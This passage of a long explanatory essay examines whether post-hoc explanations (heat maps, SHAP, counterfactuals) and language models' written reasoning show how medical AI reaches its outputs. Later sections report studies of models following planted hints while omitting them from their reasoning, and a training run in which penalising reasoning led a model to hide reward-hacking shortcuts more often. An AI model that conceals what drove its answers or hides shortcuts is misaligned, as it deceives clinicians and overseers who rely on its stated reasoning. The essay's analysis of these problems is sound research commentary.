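Suppose there are only two grids. One responds to cloudy patches and has a weight of 0.5, and the other responds to sharp rib edges and has a weight of −0.2. Real grids rarely have such clear meanings. A square of the image with a cloudiness of 2 and a rib-edge value of 1 gets 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8 and is highlighted. A square with no cloudiness and a rib-edge value of 3 gets 0.5 × 0 − 0.2 × 3 = −0.6, which is set to 0.

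In the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, a Grad-CAM heatmap starts as a 14 by 14 grid, which the software stretches smoothly over the whole image. On a chest X-ray 42 centimetres wide, each square would be 3 centimetres wide, so the smooth edges make the heatmap look more precise than it is. The heatmap also leaves out everything that counted against pneumonia, because the last step sets negative values to zero.

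When a heat map highlights the lower left lung on a chest X-ray, the radiologist learns that something in that area raised the pneumonia score. She can't tell from the map whether it was fluid, the edge of the heart or a pacemaker wire. The map is most informative when it highlights something that has no bearing on pneumonia, such as the marker that a technician placed on the film.

### Counterfactuals find the smallest change

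A counterfactual explanation describes how the patient's data would have to differ for the model to give another output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) defines it as a statement of the values that certain variables had and the other values that would have changed the score, with everything else held constant. Ideally the change is as small as possible. A program can search for it by trying altered versions of the patient's data and keeping the one closest to the original that changes the output.

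The explanation of an alert depends on the alert threshold, even when the model and the patient stay the same. The new patient in the two-input example has both signs and scores 0.60. Removing only the antibiotic order would lower the score to 0.30, and removing only the raised lactate would lower it to 0.50. If the hospital alerts above 0.40, the explanation is "without the antibiotic order, there would have been no alert". If it alerts above 0.55, removing either sign would prevent the alert, so there are two equally small explanations. If it alerts above 0.10, as it should when a missed case is nine times worse than a false alarm, only removing both signs would prevent the alert.

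Someone also has to decide what counts as a small change in measurements such as heart rate. Whether a change of ten heartbeats a minute is smaller than a change of half a unit of lactate depends on the scale. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* recommends giving people several counterfactuals, partly for this reason. It also warns that a factor may matter even if a counterfactual leaves it out. If changing a patient's race changes the score, the score depended on race, but a counterfactual that changes only the heart rate doesn't show that race was irrelevant.

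A surprised patient wants to know why the result was this and not something else, and counterfactuals come closest to answering that. They are also easy to mistake for medical advice. Cancelling the antibiotic order would stop the alert at a threshold of 0.40, but it would not help the patient and would delay his treatment. Chukwu, Schouten and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent*, argue that finding the smallest change is not enough for recommending treatment, because real treatment takes time and affects several measurements at once. Researchers could build in knowledge of how one measurement affects another, but *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) observes that such causal models are often unknown in practice.

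A counterfactual image used to audit a model may not need to be realistic. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) describes a method that starts with an image classified as healthy and copies in pixel values from similar images until the classifier labels it diseased. The auditor wants to know what makes the classifier label an image diseased, so the result need not look like any real disease. Because it may not resemble real disease, a radiologist should not use it to learn which signs to look for.

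### Causes of the score and causes of the disease

Janzing and colleagues distinguish a patient's actual characteristics from the numbers entered into the software. Changing the numbers changes the output, so it makes sense to call them causes of the output. But they point out that the output is "not a property of the external world". None of these methods shows the doctor what is causing the patient's illness.

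The clearest example is the antibiotic order, which adds 0.21 to the new patient's score in the marginal version of SHAP. Antibiotics don't cause sepsis, and if he has it they will probably help him. The order raises the score because doctors tend to give antibiotics to people who look ill. Similarly, a correct attribution for the pneumonia model would have shown asthma lowering a patient's predicted risk of death.

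*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a version of SHAP that accounts for how the inputs affect one another, for example when an infection raises both temperature and heart rate. Someone has to supply that knowledge, since the software can't infer it from the model. The method still divides a prediction among the inputs, but it can separate an input's direct effect on the prediction from its effect through other inputs.

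The dialysis dashboard at Chi Mei takes a simpler approach. Liu and colleagues report that it shows SHAP values with a notice that they don't describe causes, alongside the patient's blood pressure trend, the fluid removed and data from earlier sessions. For a nurse, the attribution then mainly shows which of those figures to check. If it points to a falling blood pressure, she can look at the trend and take the reading again. If it points to a lactate of 9, the doctor can ask whether the sample was good and what else might have raised the level. In both cases, the answer depends on evidence from the patient.

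## Can a post-hoc explanation be trusted to show how the model worked?

The two versions of SHAP ranked the same patient's lactate and antibiotic order differently, and both were correct. His doctor can still use the rankings because she can also examine him. A court that wants to know what the model did has much less evidence. Critics argue that nobody should rely on post-hoc explanations to show what a model did, and researchers have since tested the methods in several ways.

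### The critics' argument

Rudin argues that if an explanation matched everything an opaque model computes, it would be the model, and the hospital could use the explanation instead. An explanation simple enough to read must therefore differ from the model for some patients, and nobody knows in advance which ones. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong for one patient in ten, and a doctor reading one patient's explanation can't tell whether it is wrong.

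An explanation can also reproduce a model's outputs and still be wrong about how the model reached them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, commercial software that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race helped predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, and COMPAS seems to use its inputs in a way a linear model can't capture, so it could have produced the same pattern without using race.

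Rudin concludes that explanations "must be wrong". That is true of a surrogate such as LIME's, which gave the new patient 0.611 when the model gave 0.60. It is less true of SHAP, whose credits are exact facts about the model once someone has chosen the marginal version. But many other models would give this patient the same credits, so a reader can't use them to work out how the model computed its prediction. Rudin suggests calling such results "summaries of predictions", which describes SHAP well.

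Babic, Gerke and colleagues applied the argument to medicine in a 2021 article, *Beware explanations from AI in health care*. They warn of "ersatz understanding", in which a doctor thinks she understands the model because she has been given a plausible rationale, though it need not be the actual reason for the prediction. They also warn that changing a few pixels of an image can produce a very different explanation. They think post-hoc explanations could hinder accountability by making the source of a mistake harder to find. Modern systems often combine several opaque components, so an investigator would have to piece together partial explanations of each one.

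Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) object mainly to using explanations for individual patients, which they call a "false hope". Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) summarise their reasoning in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*. Explanations may help people understand a system in general, but users often can't tell whether the explanation of a single case is sensible, so they rely on intuition. If a heat map highlights the lower left lung and the radiologist sees pneumonia there, she will probably assume that the network detected it too.

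### Scrambling the network

If a heat map reflects what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this on networks that classify photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and drew a new heat map at each stage. In a second test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels. This network can only guess the label of a new image. If its heat maps look the same as those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps can't be explaining how an image relates to its correct label.

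Simple gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed the test because their maps changed when the network's parameters were randomized. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that discards negative values on the way back through the network, barely changed even when every parameter was random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in a picture without any training. Integrated gradients was harder to judge. As the researchers scrambled the network, its values soon lost their relation to the original ones, but the shape of a bird in one photograph remained visible, so anyone checking the maps by eye could easily have accepted them.

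Hatherley and colleagues, summarising the critics' case, write that any match between a post-hoc explanation and the model's reasoning is due to chance. These results don't support such a strong claim, since gradient maps and Grad-CAM clearly depend on the network. But a method can pass the test and still be misleading, because a map that changes when the network changes could misrepresent how both networks work.

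Whether a method passes also depends on how researchers set up the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that each contained more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this time, because it highlighted the right object and its maps differed from those of a random network. One likely reason the setup matters is that in a photograph of a single bird, the bird's outline is relevant whatever the network has learned.

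In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) ran the scrambling test on chest X-rays with a different standard for passing. A method passed if scrambling the network changed its map at least as much as switching to a different X-ray would. Guided backpropagation passed again, but five of the eight methods failed on X-rays of collapsed lungs and two failed on X-rays of pneumonia. If a supplier says that its heat maps have passed a sanity check, the hospital should therefore ask which check was used and which images it was run on.

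Some newer models have the map built into the network. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that the maps from one such image model changed greatly when the researchers randomised its parameters. This is encouraging, but it does more to support Rudin's advice to change the model than to improve explanations of existing models.

### Heat maps and radiologists' outlines

Arun and colleagues also compared heat maps with areas that experts had marked as diseased. They scored each map from 0 to 1, giving high scores to maps that covered the marked area and little else. For comparison, they scored networks trained specifically to locate the disease, and a fixed template that marked the average diseased area on every X-ray.

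| What marked the X-ray | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Eight heat-map methods | 0.024 to 0.224 | 0.160 to 0.519 |
| Fixed template | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

For pneumonia, seven of the eight methods did worse than a template that was the same for every patient. The exception, XRAI, scored best on both diseases. But it failed the scrambling test on both, because its maps stayed similar when the network's parameters were random. A map can evidently highlight the right area because of the shapes in the image rather than anything the network learned.

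The maps also varied between networks. When the team trained two networks of the same design on the collapsed-lung images, the similarity between their maps ranged from 0.176 to 0.643 depending on the method, where 1 means identical. Two networks trained to outline the disease scored 0.976. The heat maps may have differed because the networks reached the same answer in different ways. Still, if a hospital installs a retrained model, a radiologist could see the highlighted area move even though the diagnosis stays the same.

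*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, and a separate group of radiologists did the same to show how closely experts agree. Grad-CAM was generally the best method. On average, its overlap with the first group's outlines was 26.6% lower than the second group's, and its brightest point fell inside the outline 29.4% less often. It did worst on lung lesions, where its overlap was 76.2% lower. Its overlap was higher than the second group's on two findings, including consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung.

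These figures cover only X-rays where the network correctly detected the finding. The network recognised support devices such as tubes and pacemakers very well, with a ranking score of 0.969, but the brightest point of the map fell on the device only 35.7% of the time. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, said in Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* that the maps are "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions".

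Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the network or the heat map was at fault. This limits what any comparison with radiologists can prove. Perfectly faithful heat maps of the networks that recognised a hospital by its metal markers would do badly on such a test, because they would highlight the marker and not the lung. Agreement with a radiologist therefore shows only that a map is plausible, and if the network uses a shortcut, a plausible map would mislead someone looking for it.

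Researchers can measure faithfulness more directly by showing a network only the parts of an X-ray that a map ranks highest and checking how well its prediction recovers. In a test reported in *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*, the best method scored 0.735, revealing parts at random scored 0.683, and Grad-CAM scored only 0.594. But Grad-CAM's maps looked more focused to the researchers, who advise caution about the measure. A network may also respond strangely to an X-ray with most of it missing if it wasn't trained on such images, so a low score doesn't prove that the map was wrong.

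Developers can avoid some of this uncertainty by making the map part of the calculation. The network in *MedicalPatchNet* judges each patch of an X-ray separately and combines the results, so its map shows what each patch contributed. The network scored 0.907 on the ten findings that Saporta and colleagues used, against 0.908 for a standard network, and 0.902 against 0.911 on a wider set of 14. The map would show the radiologist which patches raised the score, but not what the network recognised inside them.

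### When two methods disagree

For records and text, the equivalent problem is that different methods name different factors. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 21 had often seen explanations of the same prediction disagree. Most cared chiefly about which features came top. The researchers therefore measured the overlap between two lists of the top k features, A and B:

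agreement = |A ∩ B| / k

If one method lists heart rate, lactate and temperature for the woman on the surgical ward and another lists heart rate, age and an antibiotic order, the agreement is one third. Stricter versions of this measure also require the shared features to be in the same position in both lists, or to push the score in the same direction.

The team compared six methods on criminal justice records, loan applications, news articles and photographs. On the news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same word the same rank less than 10% of the time. On photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP shared 95% of their top features when both worked with large patches, but two gradient methods that ranked individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001, or practically none. None of the data were medical, so the exact figures may not apply to hospitals. But disagreement tended to grow with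 the number of features, and hospital models often have hundreds.

Krishna and colleagues then showed data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked how they would choose between them. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. This might reduce confusion for doctors, but two methods can agree and both be wrong about how the model worked. Disagreement doesn't prove error either, because the methods may be measuring different things, as the two versions of SHAP do.

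Even a correctly calculated list may not tell the doctor what she wants to know. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved limits on methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its credits add up to the difference between the patient's score and a baseline, and linear if adding two models together also adds their credits. If the model could be any of a fairly wide range of functions, as a neural network could, the credits from these methods can do no better than random guessing at showing how the model behaves, for instance whether a small increase in an input would raise the output.

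Suppose two sepsis models use only heart rate. Both have an average score of 0.28 across past patients, and both give 0.60 to a patient with a heart rate of 110. Because heart rate is the only input, the explanation for each model credits it with the full difference from the average, 0.60 − 0.28 = 0.32. But at a heart rate of 115, the first model gives 0.70 and the second gives 0.50. The doctor sees the same explanation for both models, so she can't tell from it whether her patient's score will rise or fall if his heart rate increases.

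The theorems show only that the credits can fail in this way. If the developer has built the model so that a faster heart rate never lowers the score, the doctor knows the direction of the effect without looking at the credit. She could also ask for the score at a heart rate of 115. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) similarly concludes from the work of Bilodeau and colleagues that methods designed for a specific question can be much more reliable than general ones.

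### Who chooses the explanation?

Having many defensible explanations is only a minor problem when everyone wants the same thing. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) calls such situations cooperative. For example, a company developing a skin cancer detector with the doctors who will use it has good reason to make its explanations helpful. A bank that has refused someone a loan has less reason to do so, because the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the refusal. The paper calls this an adversarial context and argues that most legal demands for explanations arise in such contexts.

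The party that provides the explanation can influence it by choosing the method, its settings, the past cases used for comparison and even the model itself. In one experiment, a linear regression and a random forest made the same prediction for 94% of cases in a diabetes dataset, but their SHAP explanations could differ even for a patient who received the same prediction from both. In another, which used a common opaque model of credit risk, more than 100 different counterfactuals were available for each person. Researchers have also shown that people can deliberately manipulate explanations, but a company could instead pick a reputable method that happens to give a convenient answer, and an outsider would have trouble showing that the choice was wrong.

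Bordt and colleagues count medical diagnosis as cooperative "to a degree", but an explanation produced in a cooperative context can later be used in an adversarial one. When the alert appears at 3:15 a.m., the hospital wants the doctor to understand it. When the daughter complains a year later, the hospital's lawyers would prefer an explanation that lists lactate first, because lactate looks like independent evidence, over one that lists a colleague's antibiotic order first. The hospital could limit the temptation to pick a favourable explanation by fixing the method, settings and comparison patients before using the model. But the developer would probably have chosen these, and it has its own product to protect.

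An outside examiner needs to be able to run the model to check an explanation. Bordt and colleagues argue that the examiner should then ignore the explanation and test the model directly, for example by comparing its results across groups of patients. They call explanations "useless" at that point, which seems too strong for a model with hundreds of inputs, since an attribution can help the examiner choose which inputs to test first. But they are right that the examiner, not the hospital, should design the tests. They also admit that it isn't yet clear how much an examiner can establish just by running a model.

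### The case for useful approximations

Defenders of post-hoc explanations mostly accept that these are approximations but argue that they are still useful. Hatherley and colleagues point out that scientists learn from idealised models that are false. A physicist who ignores air resistance can still predict roughly where a ball will land. They argue that a doctor can similarly gain a functional understanding of an opaque model. If the explanations have taught her how its outputs tend to change when the inputs change, she knows something about what causes those outputs, even if she can't describe the computation. This helps her decide how much weight to give a score and explain her reasoning to the patient.

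Oh gives this idea a more exact form, called bounded factivity. An explanation may simplify as long as its users know roughly where it departs from the truth and test what they conclude from it. He adds that an interpretable model also only approximates the world. If people can learn about disease from a simple regression that fits the data imperfectly, he sees no reason in principle why they can't learn about an opaque model from an imperfect explanation.

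His main example is a study by Klein and colleagues (2024), who used several explanation methods on networks trained to detect signs of type 2 diabetes in images of the pancreas. The best network concentrated on nerve structures and on two kinds of cell that don't make insulin, although research on the disease has focused on the cells that do. The explanations also led the researchers to suspect that fat cells lie closer to the clusters of hormone-producing cells in people with diabetes. They measured the distances and confirmed this after adjusting for age, sex and body mass index.

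This is a good defence of post-hoc explanations in research, but it is less helpful to a court. Klein and colleagues could check their idea by measuring tissue, and their discovery would have been real even if the heat maps had misrepresented the network. If the daughter asks whether lactate drove her mother's score, she is asking about the model, so measurements of her mother cannot settle the question. The comparison with physics has a similar weakness. A physicist usually knows in which direction air resistance will throw off a prediction and can estimate by how much, but a doctor reading a list of factors seldom knows the direction or size of its error. Oh limits the argument to science and leaves aside questions of ethical obligation.

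Cinà and colleagues defend explanations at the bedside too. They accept that a doctor can't tell from a highlighted patch of pixels what the network recognised, but point out that many entries in a health record have a clear meaning. If an explanation lists a patient's glucose and body mass index, the doctor may be able to judge whether the output is sensible. It may also show that the model treated a blood result as harmless when she finds it worrying, which gives her a reason to distrust the score. They add that every technology can fail, and that people can learn to allow for the ways it does. Some researchers, for instance, now estimate how uncertain SHAP values are.

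They are right about records, but a sensible explanation can still be misleading, as "main factor: lactate" could be in the two-input example. A doctor can usefully reject an output because its explanation makes no medical sense, but a sensible explanation isn't enough reason to accept one.

Hatherley and colleagues also think explanations can help doctors justify their decisions when combined with information about who built the system, how reliable it is and where it is known to fail. Much of the justification comes from that other information, which the doctor can cite whether or not the list of factors is faithful.

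### Finding faults and proving reasons

Post-hoc explanations are still useful for finding faults, because people can check any fault they suggest. Attributions helped DeGrave and colleagues find the COVID-19 networks' shortcuts, and tests on X-rays from elsewhere supported the finding. Cinà and colleagues suggest that developers can also use explanations to discard medically implausible models before a trial. But an explanation that looks normal doesn't show that a model is sound. Hatherley and colleagues cite later experiments by Adebayo's group in which explanations could fail to reveal that a model relied on a misleading pattern. A radiologist who already suspects the metal marker can look for it on the map, but a faint difference in contrast between two scanners may go unnoticed.

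Researchers and doctors can also use explanations to find questions to investigate. Even Babic and colleagues accept using them to generate hypotheses. If a list prompts the doctor to check a blood result, it does no harm that the prediction was based on something else, provided she doesn't treat the list as evidence of sepsis.

A post-hoc explanation can't prove why a particular patient received a particular score. If a hospital gives a court a SHAP list as the reason for the woman's score of 41, it is presenting one of several defensible summaries. The hospital or its supplier chose that summary, and nobody can reconstruct the model's computation from it. The list might be accurate in what it includes, but the court couldn't tell from the list alone what it left out.

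An expert could answer a narrower question by rerunning the model with one input changed, as a counterfactual explanation does. Rudin's argument doesn't apply to this test, because the expert runs the model itself and not an approximation. The test may not reveal every reason for the score, but it could show a court whether the model would have issued an alert without a colleague's antibiotic order. The daughter's expert could run the same test on the model that scored her mother, if the hospital had kept that version and the inputs it received that night.

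## Does a language model's own written reasoning count as an account?

If the doctor on the surgical ward asks a language model whether her patient has sepsis, the reply can include reasons, such as a raised lactate, a temperature that fits an infection and the danger of waiting. This looks more like an account than a heat map does, because a doctor would explain a decision to a colleague or a tribunal in much the same way. *Reliability of Large Language Model Generated Clinical Reasoning in Assisted Reproductive Technology* describes written reasoning as a crucial route to explainable AI in medicine, because clinicians can scrutinise it before they trust a recommendation. But they learn how the model reached its answer only if the text accurately describes that process.

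### Reasoning, rationales and citations

Each piece of text that a language model writes becomes part of the input for the next. Reasoning written before the answer, known as a chain of thought, can therefore influence the answer. The model can use it to record intermediate steps in a problem too long to solve all at once. But the model can also get the answer directly from the question, through computation that never appears in the text. Companies often show users only a summary of the reasoning, which puts doctors another step away from what the model did.

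A rationale is the explanation a model writes when a doctor asks why it gave an answer. It can't have caused the answer, because the model wrote it later. Lindsey and colleagues, who traced the preeclampsia diagnosis inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, also asked that model how it had added 36 and 59. The model's reply described carrying the one, the standard school method, but their graph showed that one path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit.

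A citation points to an entry in the patient's record or to a publication. The doctor can use it to check a statement, but a correct citation doesn't show that the model relied on the source. A single reply may contain a chain of thought, a rationale and citations, with nothing on the screen to tell them apart.

### Testing the reasoning with a planted hint

Researchers test whether written reasoning is faithful by changing the prompt or the reasoning and asking the question again. In a hint test, they add a line such as "the correct answer is option B" when B is wrong. If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes early experiments on Claude models in which researchers instead cut the reasoning short, added mistakes to it or paraphrased it. If removing a step or adding a mistake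 doesn't change the answer, the model probably didn't depend on that part of the reasoning.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reported that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to answer a question, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. The questions weren't specifically medical. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues gave three widely used models 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, with and without a misleading hint.

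| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without a hint | 92% | 86% | 89% |
| Chose the wrong option the hint named | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Fall in accuracy, in percentage points | 65 | 69 | 74 |
| Mentioned the hint | Almost never | 51% | Almost never |

Models are trained to follow instructions, so it isn't surprising that they follow hints. The problem for accountability is that ChatGPT-5 and Gemini gave medical reasons for the wrong answer and left out the hint. The hint also influenced Claude, but Claude disclosed it, so a doctor who read its reasoning would at least have had a chance of noticing.

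In another experiment, Afolabi and colleagues had each model list up to five reasoning steps and quote the words in the question that each step relied on. They then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked again. The answer changed only about 10% of the time. This is a lower limit on how much the steps mattered, because when two findings each point to the same diagnosis, removing one leaves the other.

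The team also reports that removing steps helped more often than it harmed, and takes this as likely evidence of unfaithful reasoning. That comparison is weak because it sets the rate of improvement among the few questions a model first got wrong (8 to 14 per model) against the rate of harm among the many it got right. Overall accuracy fell slightly for all three models.

### Reasoning about the wrong question

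*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on four sets of medical questions. One question asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. When the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic", Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, still reasoned about the acute illness and gave the same answer.

They made thousands of such edits, changing a patient's age or sex, the severity of an illness, or whether a symptom was present. For the 11 models whose reasoning they could read, the new fact appeared in the reasoning only 10.5% of the time. In 72.9% of cases it didn't appear and the answer didn't change. In the remaining cases, roughly 17%, the new fact changed the answer but didn't appear in the reasoning, so a tribunal reading only the reasoning couldn't tell what had changed the answer.

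The 72.9% needs careful interpretation because keeping the same answer was usually acceptable. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. A model might also process a new fact but leave it out of its written reasoning because it doesn't affect the answer. But two other results support the same conclusion. Damaging the reasoning had almost no effect on accuracy in most models, and the nine general and medical models in the main comparison typically did no better when asked to reason first than when asked for the answer alone.

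The clinicians assessed 75 of the changed answers, and both judged 10 to be harmful. In one, the model reclassified a patient with signs of sepsis as non-urgent after the patient's demographic details were changed.

These results may not carry over to the models hospitals will use next year. Most of the models Xu and colleagues tested are small, and the newest in either study came out in 2025. These tests also used only multiple-choice questions. If a model can pick the right option without writing anything, its answer need not depend on what it writes. The answer may depend much more on the written reasoning when the model has to work through forty pages of notes, and that reasoning would then be better evidence of how the model reached its answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of evaluation methods, found no version of the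 step-removal test for free-text cases and no clinical study that compared a model's written reasoning with its internal processing.

Researchers also disagree about what a hint test proves. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) argues that a model's written reasoning does not count as an explanation. A reply, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, because any short description of a large computation leaves things out, and an omission is different from a false statement. This is a reasonable defence of the text as a partial description, but it helps a hospital less. If the omitted influence decided the answer, a court needs to know about it even if every sentence in the text is true.

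### What happens when training penalises the reasoning?

A developer might try to solve the problem by training the model to write better reasons, but this can go wrong. Developers often train models by rewarding good solutions and penalising shortcuts, such as a program that passes its tests without doing the job. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which the penalty was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

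Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in Cheng's *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), also reports that signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned in the reasoning, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention shortcuts less often. It is weaker evidence about why shortcuts became more common, since that could also happen in ordinary training.

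The run was small, had nothing to do with medicine and wasn't part of any product. Still, a medical developer could easily make a similar mistake through a deliberate training choice. Suppose the developer pays doctors to grade the model's reasoning and rewards text that cites examination findings and guidelines. The model will learn to write such text whether or not those findings determined its answer. If some of its answers depend on the patient's insurance status, the doctors will mark down any reasoning that mentions it, and the model may learn to stop mentioning insurance status while still using it. The reasoning would then be more convincing as a justification but less useful for understanding how the model reached its answer.

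Google cites the accident to illustrate why it avoids penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. A hospital can ask its supplier whether anyone trained the model on the content of its reasoning, and should be more suspicious of a polished rationale if so. Cheng notes that models also differ in how well they control what they write in their reasoning when told to, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on this than any current model.

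Language models may also soon write out less of their reasoning. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers believe OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that AI must not become more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it, and treats this as a matter of accountability.

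### Can unfaithful reasons still be useful?

A doctor can check a reason against the patient's record and the medical evidence, which may help them audit the answer even if the reason played no part in producing it. Xu and colleagues allow for this. They call reasoning "decorative" if it doesn't drive the answer, which is a weaker criticism than saying it misdescribes how the model reached the answer. Babic and colleagues' comparison with appeal judges, who review only the stated reasons, supports this view.

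Written reasons expose some errors that a bare answer would hide. *Lightweight Language Models are Prone to Reasoning Errors* describes a model that wrote that a patient was not intubated and therefore belonged in the group on invasive mechanical ventilation, which requires intubation. Anyone with clinical training can reject that sentence without knowing how the model works. Researchers can also compare a model's reasoning with that of medical experts, as *Medical reasoning in LLMs* does for DeepSeek R1. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* points out that a model may reach the right diagnosis without citing guideline evidence or considering the alternatives. A doctor who reads the reasons can see that the alternatives are missing.

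The statements may also be mostly accurate. In the study by Afolabi and colleagues, five physicians rated the three models' replies to 30 questions that members of the public had posted online. For each model, they flagged invented facts in at most 0.7% of their ratings. Accurate replies aren't necessarily faithful, though, because a model could use only true facts to justify an answer it reached in some other way.

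### A note with four true facts

Suppose the doctor on the surgical ward types: "67, two days after bowel surgery, sepsis alert at 3.15. I think she's septic. Start antibiotics?" The software attaches the patient's record and the hospital's guidelines, and the model replies:

> Sepsis is likely. Her heart rate rose from 84 to 118 between 2.00 and 3.05. Her lactate at 2.50 was 3.1 mmol/L, which is raised. Her temperature is 38.1°C. The hospital guideline advises antibiotics within an hour when sepsis is likely. Start antibiotics now.

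Each of the four statements between the diagnosis and the advice links to a source that supports it. The woman turns out not to have sepsis and reacts badly to the drug. An expert working for her daughter reruns the saved model on the saved inputs. Because a language model's output is partly random, the expert runs each version 20 times.

The model recommends immediate antibiotics 19 times when given the doctor's question as she typed it. When the expert removes the words "I think she's septic", it does so 4 times. In the other 16 runs, it mentions a fall in haemoglobin, suggests that the woman may be bleeding and advises examining her first. When the expert puts those words back and removes the lactate result, the model recommends antibiotics 18 times.

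The doctor's own suspicion therefore influenced the recommendation far more than the lactate did, and the note doesn't mention it. She may have read the reply as an independent opinion, although it largely repeated her own with references added. The table shows how much the note would help a forum.

| Question from the forum | Can the note answer it? |
|---|---|
| Were the heart rate, lactate and temperature as stated? | Yes, by following the links |
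| Does the guideline support antibiotics when sepsis is likely? | Yes, by reading the guideline |
| Was sepsis likely, given everything in the record? | Only in part, because the note leaves out the haemoglobin |
| Did the lactate lead the model to its advice? | No, someone has to rerun the model |
| Would the advice have been the same without the doctor's remark? | No, for the same reason |
| Why did the doctor follow the advice, and had she examined the patient? | No, only the doctor can answer |

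The note gives the forum something to check and contest, which a heat map of a lung barely does. It is relevant to whether antibiotics were justified, though a fair judgement also needs the evidence the note left out. But it is a misleading description of how the model arrived at its advice. A hospital that gave the note to the daughter as "the AI's reasons" would be presenting a case for the treatment as an explanation of the model's advice.

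### How often do the sources support the text?

The links in the invented note all worked, but a doctor can't assume that of a real one. A Stanford team led by Kevin Wu and Eric Wu tested seven language models on 800 medical questions for *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, published in 2025. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses weren't fully supported by the sources they cited, and some sources contradicted the text. GPT-4o with web search did better than most, but about 30% of its individual statements were unsupported, and nearly half its responses weren't fully supported.

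Those models are now old, and newer ones that retrieve documents before writing may well do better. The questions were also general, with sources on the web, so the figures don't show how often a link to a patient's own record would fail. A hospital can measure that by having clinicians open the links in a few hundred drafts. They should count missing sources separately from real sources that don't support the sentence, because software can detect the first problem much more easily.

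A note could score perfectly on that check and still omit the haemoglobin result, because the links only cover facts the note mentions. Liu and colleagues warn that a generated narrative can seem clinically coherent when its factual basis is incomplete, and suggest that the software sometimes refuse to answer or ask a person for the missing information. The hospital's log of the model's inputs would show whether the software failed to retrieve the haemoglobin result or the model received it and omitted it.

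Liu and colleagues also want the software to label generated text as a draft, keep it out of the medical record until an authorised clinician confirms it, and save the clinician's changes. These steps matter because the doctor who signs the note adopts its reasons as her own. If she ordered antibiotics because she already suspected sepsis and the software's output matched her suspicion, a signed note that gives the lactate as the reason misstates both why she acted and how the model produced its output. She would have to rewrite it to record her earlier suspicion, her examination findings, and how much weight she gave to the software's advice.

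## Do explanations help clinicians catch a wrong output?

If the doctor on the surgical ward signs the language model's note and its advice is wrong, an inquiry may blame her for accepting it. That is fair only if she could have recognised the error, and developers often offer explanations as the way to do so. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam predicted that explanations of individual cases wouldn't help much, but their article was a viewpoint and didn't test the prediction. Other researchers have run experiments that give clinicians some wrong outputs, with or without explanations.

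### How strong is the pull of a wrong suggestion?

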